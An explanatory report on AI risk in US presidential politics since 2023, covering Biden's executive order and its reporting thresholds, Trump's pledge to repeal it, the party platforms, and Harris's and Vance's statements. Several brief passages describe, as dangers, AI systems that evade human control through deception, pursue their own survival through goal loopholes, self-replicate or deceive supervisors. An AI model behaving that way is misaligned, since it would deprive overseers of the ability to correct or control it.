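# AI Risk in US Presidential Campaigns since 2023

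## Kinds of AI risk and how they reached presidential politics in 2023

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of US presidential politics in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT late in 2022. Within months, politicians were taking questions about deepfakes, lost jobs and human extinction. Before then, the main presidential candidate to raise the subject had been Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic nomination and warned that automation would destroy jobs. According to Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024), no candidate mentioned AI in a general-election debate until 10 September 2024, when Vice President Kamala Harris raised it while debating Donald Trump. By then the two parties already disagreed about the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023.

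### Two kinds of risk under one word

In politics, "AI risk" refers to two different things. One is near-term harm, the damage that AI already does or is about to do: deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), fraud, bias, job loss, harm to children and higher power bills. In his *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden described how a fraudster can use AI to imitate someone's voice from a three-second recording and persuade relatives that the person is in trouble and needs money.

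Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or human extinction, or ends human control over events, through misuse or by itself. The standard example of misuse is a person with no scientific training using an AI model to design and make a biological weapon. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told a Senate committee in 2023 how AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone intending harm. In his scenario, developers give a system a goal that implies its own survival, the system exploits a loophole in that goal, and people may get only a few chances to correct the mistake. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects his testimony with similar statements.

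Prosecutors can count the victims of voice-clone scams, but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the case for preventing one rests on forecasts and on an argument about stakes. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whom Wasil and Durgin quote, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity deserves attention, because one-in-a-thousand events do happen. A sceptic can reply that the same argument applies to any imaginable disaster unless someone defends the probability. Fraud and civil-rights law already covers much of the near-term harm, and labels on synthetic media might cover some more, whereas catastrophic risk calls for tests before release or limits on what companies may build.

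A candidate who promises to "address the risks of AI" could mean a rule on robocalls or a halt to the most advanced research, and listeners tend to assume the meaning they already care about. In 2024, Harris talked mainly about harms to individuals. Scientific American noted that J.D. Vance, Trump's running mate, named chatbots' political bias against conservatives as one of the biggest risks. That is also a near-term harm, though probably not one that Harris's supporters had in mind. Politicians who use race framing, which presents AI policy mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win, see the danger as going too slowly.

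Nothing forces a choice between the two kinds, and most of the people who raised the alarm in 2023 named both.

### From ChatGPT to the White House

ChatGPT spread faster than any consumer application before it. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Congress also paid more attention to AI. The Brookings Institution (2024), a Washington think tank, counted 298 AI bills introduced since the Congress that began in 2017. Of these, 183, or about 60 percent, came after ChatGPT's launch, in roughly the last fifth of the period. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the time of the count. The lack of such a law is one reason the presidency, and therefore the presidential race,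 came to matter so much for AI policy.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. (Training is the long computation that fits a model to huge amounts of data.) *Pause Giant AI Experiments* raises both kinds of risk in four consecutive questions, which concern propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilization. It also called for governments to track very capable systems and large pools of computing power, and to promote watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-made content. Biden's order included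 versions of both ideas seven months later.

Yang, a former presidential candidate, signed the call to pause AI development along with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 others, according to Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). In *You can't trust A.I*, Vanham (2023) presented Yang's signature as part of Yang's advice that companies should wait before adopting the technology. According to ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation, an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google, warned that a pause would let China gain an advantage. This objection was raised almost immediately and remained the main one over the next three years.

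The more extreme fears still sounded odd at the White House. The reporter Peter Doocy read the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, a prediction by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth would die, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre laughed at his delivery and answered that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

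Two months later, the same fear gained more respected backers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, released a 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Democratic congressman Ted Lieu. The sentence proposes no law, agency or limit, which made it easy to sign but leaves open what any signatory would support. It was useful to politicians mostly as cover, because anyone who raised extinction after May 2023 could point out that the people building the technology shared the concern. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also raised the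 "immediate" risks of malicious use and misinformation in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

In July Biden brought seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to the White House to announce voluntary promises. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists promises to test the security of their models before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity. Fifteen companies had joined by October. The promises had no legal force, and the administration implied this when it announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* that an executive order would follow.

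### What the Biden order did

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order) on 30 October 2023, when he was already running for re-election, so a challenger could attack the policy in the campaign. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Because it needs no vote in Congress, a later president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with the Biden order on 20 January 2025.

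Most of the subjects in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI were near-term harms, and on those he mainly gave instructions to federal agencies. The Commerce Department was to write guidance on watermarking. Other agencies were to tell landlords, benefits programs and federal contractors how to keep algorithms from discriminating, and to study AI's effects on the labor market. These parts affected private companies indirectly, if at all.

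Section 4.2 was different, because it put a legal duty on companies. The official text, which the government published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in the Federal Register (2023), gives the dangerous class of system a name, "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, this means a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples of such a threat:

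- the model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- it enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- it permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

The third is the loss-of-control scenario, in a legal definition, about seven months after Jean-Pierre's laugh.

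A company developing such a model had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its security and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Until official test guidance existed, the company had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

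The definition turns on what a model can do, and nobody knows that until the model exists. So the drafters added a stand-in that a company can calculate in advance, the amount of computation that goes into training. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For models that learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA, the line was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can become dangerous with much less computation. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. There the line was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections. The two figures fit together. A cluster exactly at the line, running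 at its full theoretical speed, would reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall short of theoretical speed and would take longer.

Computation is a crude proxy for danger. A better training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model could exceed it. The drafters seem to have known this, since they told the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

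Crossing the threshold only triggered a reporting requirement. Section 4.2 does not require companies to prove that a model is safe, and it gives no official the power to block a release. At the signing, however, Biden said that companies would have to "prove" their most powerful systems safe before anyone could use them, which would have led voters who heard only the speech to think that the United States now licensed AI. The White House's summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is closer to the text. It states that companies must notify the government when they train one of these systems and share their safety results.

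Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for his legal authority. The 1950 law gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, and he compared this use of it to wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines. Brookings reports that conservative critics called this an abuse of the act and predicted that needless regulation would stifle innovation. The legal complaint has some weight even for people who like the policy, because Congress had not voted for a reporting system for AI models. The complaint about burden looks weaker, because companies had to hand over information about only a small number of very expensive projects. Brookings judged the reporting rules to be among the only legally binding transparency requirements for developers of the most powerful models, and expected their loss to be the most significant effect of a repeal. So the part of the order that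 mattered most in the 2024 dispute was aimed largely at catastrophic risk, although the campaigns mostly talked about other AI issues.

Two days after the signing, Britain opened the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration, as did the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers fairness, privacy and deceptive content. It also acknowledges that frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, has the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no enforceable duties. Harris led the American delegation, and in a speech in London she gave priority to present harms.

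She also announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that the institute was to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to run tests. A year later the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that the institute had signed testing agreements with leading AI companies and had tested one new model before its release. These tests were separate from the compulsory reports and required the companies' agreement.

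### Where campaign positions show, and how firm they are

Candidates and parties make different kinds of statements at different stages of a presidential race. Candidates usually declare between the winter after the midterm elections and the following summer. Debates among rivals for a party's nomination start in the second half of that year, and state primaries run through the first half of the next. That summer, each party holds a convention and adopts a platform, its official list of policies. The nominees normally debate each other in the autumn, before the November vote.

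Candidates give interviews and hold rallies throughout the campaign. In an interview the host picks the subject, and the candidate may be speaking about it for the first time. A line repeated at many rallies is better evidence of a candidate's position, because the campaign has chosen to keep it. Platforms and campaign websites have the most careful wording, but a platform states the party's positions, which its nominee may ignore, and staff can rewrite a website overnight. Debates reach the most voters but leave the least room for detail.

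Positions on AI are harder to establish for the period after the midterms because, as of early December 2026, most of the people the press discusses for 2028 have not declared. Federal law generally treats people as candidates once they raise or spend more than $5,000 on a campaign, but those who are only "testing the waters" can put off registering. These potential candidates have no campaign websites with AI policies, so their views have to come from speeches, books, podcasts and official acts. Official acts may be the most informative, such as when a governor signs or vetoes a bill or a senator sponsors one or votes against it.

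Statements also differ in how much they pin the speaker down. It helps to sort them into three grades, shown here with an invented candidate:

- A **remark** is a comment. "This AI stuff scares me, and it ought to scare you."
- A **position** is a stated view on what government should do. "Washington should test the most powerful models before companies release them."
- A **commitment** is a pledge that names a law, order or agency and whom it binds. "In my first week I will sign an order that makes every company training a model above 10²⁶ operations send its safety results to the Commerce Department."

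The grade measures how easily someone can later check a statement against what the speaker did, not whether the idea is good. A promise to cancel a named order, freeing the companies it binds, is as much a commitment as a promise to issue one. "I will make these companies prove their products are safe" sounds firm, but it is only a position because it names no law or agency.

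## Trump in 2024: AI as a danger, and a promise to repeal Biden's order

During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and promised to repeal the main federal rules on the most powerful AI models. The danger he described was nearly always government censorship or fakes that nobody can detect, so the two statements are less contradictory than they look.

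Trump's first term gave little hint that he would pledge to repeal Biden's order. In 2019, according to Fortune, he became the first president to sign an executive order about AI. He told federal agencies to make AI research a priority and to "protect civil liberties, privacy and American values" when they applied the technology. In 2020 he signed a second order, on agencies' own use of AI. According to Scientific American, it required them to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance no longer matched its intended use. The Biden administration kept the 2020 policies.

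### December 2023: a pledge about censorship

Trump promised to cancel Biden's order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. The Iowa caucuses, the first contest for the Republican nomination, were 44 days away. AI took up less than a minute of the roughly 77-minute speech, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023). After accusing Biden and his allies of wanting to control Americans' speech, social media, cars and dishwashers, Trump claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted that week to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". Trump said that on his first day back in office he would cancel Biden's order on AI and also forbid anyone to use AI to censor what Americans say.

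Trump was warning of political censorship by the government, but his evidence was thin. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* presented the story that Mayorkas had admitted his department targets citizens only as Trump's claim. It reported that Mayorkas had spoken in favor of AI and called it on the "right path" to dealing with its own risks, including misinformation, which is far from such an admission. There was a real grievance behind Trump's claim, though. The federal government was helping to fund iVerify, a United Nations-backed program that helps developing countries identify false claims, and Republicans had attacked the funding as contrary to the First Amendment.

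This grievance was only loosely connected to the Biden order. The order's binding section dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and systems that evade human control, and an agency could have used AI to monitor political posts with or without the order. Trump would therefore have needed his second promise, the ban, to address the danger he described.

Trump's promise to cancel Biden's order was a commitment, since he named the order and a date, and it was clear which companies would be freed from its requirements. His proposed ban on using AI to censor speech was only a position. He named no law or agency, and he did not say whether the ban would apply only to the government or also to social media companies, which use AI to remove posts. Including the companies would be far more contentious, since they could raise First Amendment objections of their own.

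### February 2024: "maybe the most dangerous thing"

Trump made his best-known remark about the danger of AI after Maria Bartiromo, a Fox Business host, asked him about a central bank digital currency, a form of electronic money that the Federal Reserve might issue. He called the currency dangerous because "one day you don't have any money in your account", then moved on to AI, which he said was "maybe" more dangerous than anything else "because there's no real solution". The Washington Times (2024) quotes him at greatest length, but its opening sentence omits the "maybe".

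Trump's examples of the danger concerned faked videos rather than machines overpowering people. Someone had made a video in which he appeared to give a speech for a product he had never endorsed, and he said viewers could not tell the difference. Coinspeaker (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, quoted him extending the concern to war: "You can get that into wars and other things." He said even experts could not spot the changes and called this "a tremendous problem in terms of security". The interview appeared on 2 February, shortly after a robocall imitating Biden's voice had told New Hampshire residents not to vote.

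Scientific American described Trump's attitude as "vague resignation". That fits his comment that there was "no real solution", but in the same interview he also said that "something has to be done about this", and quickly. He did not specify what should be done or by whom, beyond saying that "they better get working on" it.

Trump had already promised to cancel one of the few federal efforts against AI-made fakes, Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to write guidance on watermarks for AI-made content. A supporter could argue that the guidance would probably have stopped few of the fakes that bothered Trump, because a fraudster can choose software that adds no watermark. But Trump did not make that argument, and he proposed nothing in place of the guidance. Later in the campaign, he himself shared fake images that showed Taylor Swift's fans supporting him.

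### June 2024: a faked missile launch, China and electricity

Trump spoke about AI at greater length on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of Logan Paul, a YouTuber and professional wrestler. The episode came out on 13 June and passed two million views on YouTube within a day, according to The American Conservative's *Trump Expands Audience with Influencer Logan Paul*. The Politico newsletter *It's Trump's 'technopoly' now* (Robertson, 2024) called his remarks on the podcast his most extensive public comments on AI to date.

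Trump repeated much of his February material and added a scenario about nuclear war. He again described a fake advertisement, now one so good that he wondered whether he had forgotten making it. He then imagined a fake of the president announcing that the United States had launched thirteen nuclear missiles, which would land in a little under thirteen minutes. Trump said he had asked Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whether Russia or China could tell that the announcement was fake, and that Musk had answered that there was "no way". According to Spectrum News 13 (2024), Trump reasoned that the other country would have to check "a certain code" to authenticate the message, might run out of time, and might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

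TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024) offered two precedents for this fear. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly detected five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose to ignore it. In 2016 Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, directed a nuclear threat at Israel after believing a fake news story. The 2016 case is closer to Trump's scenario because a fabrication fooled a senior official, though he responded only with words. The 1983 case supports the fear only in part. The false alarm came from military sensors, and a country with such sensors would check them for missiles before trusting a video. A fake would be most dangerous in the middle of a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack.

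In this podcast interview, Trump described a catastrophic risk, mass death through the misuse of AI. In his scenario, one person makes the fake and another launches the missiles. He mentioned loss of control only when he referred to "those people that say it takes over the human race", and he did not say that he agreed with them. That clause is not enough to show that Trump himself feared an AI takeover.

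Trump said the United States had to "take the lead over China" in AI. He added that AI needs enormous amounts of electricity and that environmentalists' objections could "hold us back". TIME noted that chips and skilled people had mattered more than energy up to then, although Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said in April that energy could become the bottleneck. Trump also said that "super geniuses" in San Francisco had helped him make sense of AI and had given his campaign $12 million. He went on to repeat their view about electricity, though this does not show that donors changed his mind.

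Trump was also impressed by AI. In *‘You’re fired!’*, Bedigan (2024) quoted him as saying that AI could "be really used for good" and that someone had used it to rewrite one of his speeches in about 15 seconds. He predicted, mostly as a joke, that speechwriters would lose their jobs, and he discussed no other kind of job loss in the reported passages. The Biden campaign shared a clip of the remarks.

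Trump's comments on deepfakes, AI takeover and speechwriters were remarks rather than policy positions. His calls for the US to take the lead over China and produce more electricity were positions, but loose ones, because he didn't name anything the government would do to reach those goals.

### July 2024: the Republican platform

The Republican Party adopted its first new platform since 2016 at its July convention in Milwaukee. The AI plank has two sentences. In the first, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they called dangerous. They complained that it "hinders AI Innovation" and forces "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the people who build AI. The second reads: "In its place, Republicans support AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing."

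Party platforms often matter little to nominees, but this one closely tracked Trump's own rally speeches, and he reportedly drafted and edited parts of it. Its terms need some unpacking:

- **Hinders AI innovation.** This is the complaint about burden, and it applies best to the reporting duties, the part of the order that bound private developers.
- **Radical leftwing ideas.** The drafters did not define them. The most likely target is the order's concern with discrimination. Brookings quoted its warning that irresponsible AI systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" and described Trump's view as the inverse.
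- **Free speech.** In Iowa, Trump had used the idea against government censorship. Among his allies it also covered chatbots that favor the left, which is a complaint about companies.
- **Human flourishing.** This is a philosopher's term for people living well. Almost anyone could endorse it, and as policy it rules nothing in or out.

The promise to repeal the order commits the party, in writing, to what Trump had already promised in Iowa. The second sentence states a position too general for anyone to show later that Trump had broken it. The Trump campaign did not respond when reporters asked for more details, according to Fortune.

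Fortune (2024) interpreted the plank as support for "accelerationists", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. That fairly describes the effect of its first sentence, but Trump hardly campaigned on the plank. In his 92-minute convention speech, he mentioned AI once, to say that it would require "twice the electricity that's available now in our country".

### Vance and the outside allies

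Trump's running mate, Senator J.D. Vance of Ohio, was a former venture capitalist with ties to Silicon Valley investors who opposed AI regulation. He accepted that some uses of AI were harmful, but at a Senate hearing in July he said he worried that concern about them was justifying "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would "entrench the tech incumbents". The argument, which applies to preemptive rules in general, is that large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams and small rivals cannot, so a rule meant to restrain the large companies may protect them.

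Vance also thought that one of the biggest risks of AI was an "insane political bias" against conservatives in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The best version of his worry is that a few companies supply the chatbots that a great many people consult, and if those chatbots all lean the same way, even slightly, they could shift opinion without any user noticing.

The evidence suggests that large language models lean left, but only modestly. Scientific American cited several studies, including a 2024 report in the journal PLOS ONE on how ChatGPT, Gemini and 22 other systems answered political questions. Most large language models gave centrist or moderately left-leaning answers, and the magazine called Vance's claim "overblown and inaccurate". "Overblown" seems right, but "inaccurate" is harsher than the findings justify, because he was right about the direction. The test questions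 are also a limited measure, since a model may answer a quiz differently from how it responds to someone who asks for help with an essay. Vance attached no proposal to his statement.

Groups allied with Trump gave more detail than his campaign did. Press reports that summer described a draft executive order from his allies that would start a series of large military AI projects and review existing regulations. Nelson and Fields-Meyer (2024), in *The AI Dangers of a Second Trump Presidency*, wrote that Trump-allied think tanks also planned to leave AI companies responsible for assessing the safety of their own tools. These plans are evidence of what people around Trump wanted, but they are not campaign statements by Trump, so this report does not grade them.

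### The argument over repeal

Supporters of repeal made the economic case most forcefully. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who endorsed Trump, said on a podcast that Americans were about to "deliberately hamstring" themselves "through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. His partner Ben Horowitz read the Republican plank aloud and approved of it. The two had discussed their proposals with Trump over dinner. Andreessen especially objected to government scrutiny of models based on how much computation they use. He also sat on the board of Meta, a large AI developer, and so had an interest in the outcome.

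The claim that the order was hurting small firms in 2024 is weak, because its reporting requirement began at 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a start-up would use to adapt an existing model. Alondra Nelson and Ami Fields-Meyer, who had advised Biden and Harris on technology in the White House, argued that the order helped small firms and start-ups get a foothold in AI.

The complaint is stronger when applied to the order's later effects. Computation gets cheaper, and if its price halved every two years, training at a fixed threshold would cost about a thirtieth as much after ten years. A rule written for a few very large companies would by then cover many ordinary ones. Small firms also build on models that large companies release, so they would suffer if reporting duties made those companies more reluctant to release them. Defenders can answer that Biden had told the Commerce Department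 to keep the threshold up to date. The dispute then depends on whether one trusts an agency to raise a threshold once it has the power to demand reports. In July 2024 the reporting system was less than a year old, so neither side had much of a record to cite. When the Trump administration cancelled the order in January 2025, it gave unnecessary burden as its reason (Fortune, 2025).

The free-speech case for repeal is that officials who define "safe" or "unbiased" AI gain influence over what chatbots say. A company that reports to the government has reason to please it, even if no official ever orders a change. Nelson and Fields-Meyer saw the "Radical Leftwing ideas" label as an attack on ordinary protections for workers, consumers and civil rights. They gave the example of tenant-screening software that discriminates against qualified applicants, and stopping such discrimination censors nobody.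 Both sides have a point, because the order covered so many subjects. Trump could have dropped the guidance he disliked and kept the rest, but he promised to cancel the whole order. The free-speech argument also creates a problem for its supporters, because a government that set out to remove left-wing bias from chatbots would have to judge their political content too.

Nelson and Fields-Meyer argued more broadly that repeal would leave people to fend for themselves. They listed patients who lose benefits because of an algorithm, workers under automated surveillance and teenage girls who are victims of deepfake nudes, and they called the pledge "a campaign promise to Big Tech". This overstates what the order did for such people. Most of its provisions on present harms were instructions to agencies, and fraud and discrimination would stay illegal without it. Their argument is stronger on dangers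 that no existing law covered. They mentioned AI tools that could help someone engineer dangerous biological materials, and the reports the order required gave the government a chance to learn of such a problem before the public did.

The remaining objection concerned Biden's authority to demand the reports under the Defense Production Act. If one president may use a national-defense law to demand information about software because it could become dangerous, a later president may do the same to an industry that Democrats want to protect. Nelson and Fields-Meyer answered that Biden acted because Congress had not led, but that does not show that the law allowed it. A statute requiring the same reports would have met this objection and kept the information coming. Congress had not passed one, and the Republican platform did not propose one.

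## Biden and Harris in 2024: present harms first

Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, whose AI executive order Trump was promising to repeal, usually described AI's risks as harm already happening to particular people. Harris argued for this emphasis most fully in London in November 2023, nine months before she became the Democratic nominee. As the nominee, she talked less about risk and more about beating China.

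### Harris in London: "existential for him"

Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI and a day before she joined the Bletchley Park summit. She began with catastrophic risks, warning of cyberattacks on a new scale and of "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, official transcript, 2023). She said these threats are often called existential because they could end humanity, and that they demand global action.

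She then argued that some harms already under way "to many people, also feel existential", and gave four examples:

- an older man loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm;
- an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs;
- a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition;
- people cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-made disinformation.

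She asked whether the first case was not "existential for him", the second for the woman, the third for the man's family and the last for democracy. She concluded that AI safety has to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals.

Harris uses "existential" in two senses in this argument. An existential threat is usually one that could end humanity, but she also applies the term to a threat that wrecks a particular life. A court can free the young father and at least partly compensate him, but nobody could undo an extinction. Harris partly conceded the difference when she said that present harms "feel" existential. Her conclusion holds without the second sense, though, because a government that promises safe AI has good reason to care about wrongful imprisonment, whatever it calls the harm.

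Harris's definition of safety makes a practical difference. Under a narrow definition, a company could call its product safe once it was useless to bioweapon makers, but Harris's would also require the company to ask whether the product denies sick people their benefits. She also considered the people affected by these systems, who had little say in how companies built or sold them.

The argument is weaker as a reason to put present harms first. If prison is existential for one man, then an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would be existential a million times over. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was one chance in a thousand of such an attack. The expected loss would be

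1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 deaths,

which is large enough to compete with most present harms. So Harris's reasoning supports adding present harms to the list, but their rank depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether governments can do anything to prevent it. She addressed neither question in London.

Harris also left out the risk of losing control of AI systems. Both of her catastrophic examples involved people misusing AI. Biden's executive order, issued two days earlier, listed evasion of human control among the dangers that triggered its reporting duty, so her account of catastrophic risk was narrower than her own administration's legal text. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* described the speech as a call to go beyond "existential" fears, which is fair because she asked governments to manage all the dangers and dismissed none of them.

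Under the three grades, Harris's passage about existential harm is a remark. Her call for legislation "that strengthens AI safety without stifling innovation" is a position, because she named no bill. She said that without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, so companies' voluntary promises could only be a first step toward a law. When she said developers would have to submit safety test results, she was describing the order, not making a new pledge.

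### Biden's campaign year

Biden's most prominent campaign-year statement on AI came in the State of the Union address on 7 March 2024. He asked Congress to pass privacy legislation to protect children online, then said two short sentences about AI. According to the CBS News transcript quoted in VentureBeat's *Pres Biden calls upon Congress to ban AI voice impersonation* (2024), he first urged lawmakers to make use of AI's promise and "protect us from its peril", then to ban AI voice impersonation "and more". CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported the first sentence as a call to harness AI "to protect us from peril", which would make AI the source of protection rather than the danger. It called the speech "light on specifics".

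Voice cloning had affected Biden personally. Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024) noted that somebody had cloned his voice for a robocall scam that January. The issue also suited a national speech, since anyone's voice could be cloned and few people defend fraud.

Biden's proposed ban on AI voice impersonation was popular but too vague to count as a commitment. Taken literally, it would stop a film studio from recreating an actor's voice with his permission, or a patient who can no longer speak from using a synthetic copy of her own voice. Biden presumably meant deceptive impersonation. He did not say whether the law should bind the person who makes the fake, the company that sells the software or the telephone network that carries the call. The choice matters because, as VentureBeat pointed out, open-source cloning tools were already available beside commercial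 ones, and a rule for sellers would do little about software that anyone can copy for free.

Biden's campaign, meanwhile, was trying to make the most of AI. *Democrats race to design ways to best use AI in 2024 campaign* (Subramanian, 2024) described a "fevered race" with Republicans to exploit it best. A campaign can consistently use AI to draft fundraising emails and oppose fake voices, but this does mean that Biden treated AI as an ordinary campaign tool with some bad uses.

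Biden left the race on 21 July. Five days later his staff briefed him on AI, national security and progress in carrying out his executive order on AI, according to a White House (2024) readout. The readout ends with a pledge that America would lead in "seizing the promise and managing the risks of AI". The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the fact sheet that accompanied her London speech, had used nearly the same words, and the Democratic platform later used them as the heading of its AI passage. The phrase is a remark rather than a policy commitment, because almost any AI policy would fit it.

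### The Democratic platform

Delegates adopted the platform by voice vote on 19 August, the first day of the party's convention in Chicago, but it is poor evidence of what Harris wanted. According to Axios' *Democrats unveil 2024 platform ahead of convention kickoff* (2024), the platform committee wrote it before Biden withdrew, and the text still refers to his goals for a second term. Murray (2024) made the same point in the headline *DNC adopts platform that echoes Biden more than Harris*.

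The 2024 Democratic platform has seven paragraphs on AI, while the Republican platform has two sentences. The Democratic paragraphs are in a chapter on goals that Democrats thought both parties shared, between sections on online privacy and cancer research. Democrats wrote that people were using AI to "clone voices, commit fraud, institutionalize bias, and undermine democracy". These are all near-term harms, and they overlap heavily with the examples Harris gave in London.

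The Democrats' promises also put present harms first. The party would ban voice impersonations, and Biden would act to strengthen protections in health care, finance, education, housing and transportation. Workers would get a voice in how employers use AI and a fair share of any gains. The party would also prioritize AI safety research and invest in the AI Safety Institute so the institute could write guidelines and benchmarks for "evaluating dangerous capabilities".

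The phrase "dangerous capabilities" is the closest the AI passage comes to mentioning catastrophic risk. People who test AI models usually use it for skills such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving a supervisor. The drafters did not explain the phrase, and few delegates are likely to have known this meaning. The drafters called climate change "existential" three times in the foreign-policy chapter but never applied the word to AI.

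One sentence overstates the institute's power, describing it as created by the administration to set standards for testing powerful models "to ensure safety before public release". The institute could test a model before release only if the company agreed, and it could not delay a release.

The Democratic platform praised Biden's restrictions on exports of AI chips and promised to "outcompete China". It also named "guardrails on the safe usage of artificial intelligence" as a possible area of cooperation between the US and Chinese governments. That was the most specific idea for international cooperation on AI in either party's platform.

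None of the AI pledges qualifies as a commitment. The ban on voice impersonation is as vague as it was in March, and the platform includes no mechanism for sharing gains with workers. The pledge on the AI Safety Institute comes closest because it names an agency, but it specifies no funding and places no requirements on companies. The Republicans' promise to repeal one named order was much shorter and much easier to check. A Democrat could fairly answer that a party in power has less need for new promises. Biden's order was already in force, the platform praised it as a landmark, and a Democratic president could have left it in place.

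### Harris as nominee: "America, not China"

Harris gave AI one line in her *Presidential Nomination Acceptance Speech* (2024), delivered three days after the delegates voted on the platform. In the part about military strength and allies, she promised to make sure "we lead the world into the future on space and artificial intelligence" and that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". She mentioned no danger from AI, either to individuals or to humanity, and left out the platform's idea of guardrails agreed with China.

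Harris used the same theme in her debate with Trump on 10 September. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for binding safety rules, had predicted in *The Harris-Trump Debate + Safe AI* (2024) that the candidates would be asked about AI at least once. Instead, Harris raised it herself during an exchange about tariffs. According to the trade news site Manufacturing Dive, she accused Trump of selling American chips to China that helped it modernize its military, and said the country should invest in American technology "so that we win the race on A.I. and quantum computing". It was the first mention of AI in a general-election debate, but the danger she described was a stronger Chinese army, which was unrelated to the risks she had described in London.

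The line about winning the race includes a goal and a broad method, investment, so it counts as a loose position. The convention line is even looser because Harris did not say how the government would secure the lead.

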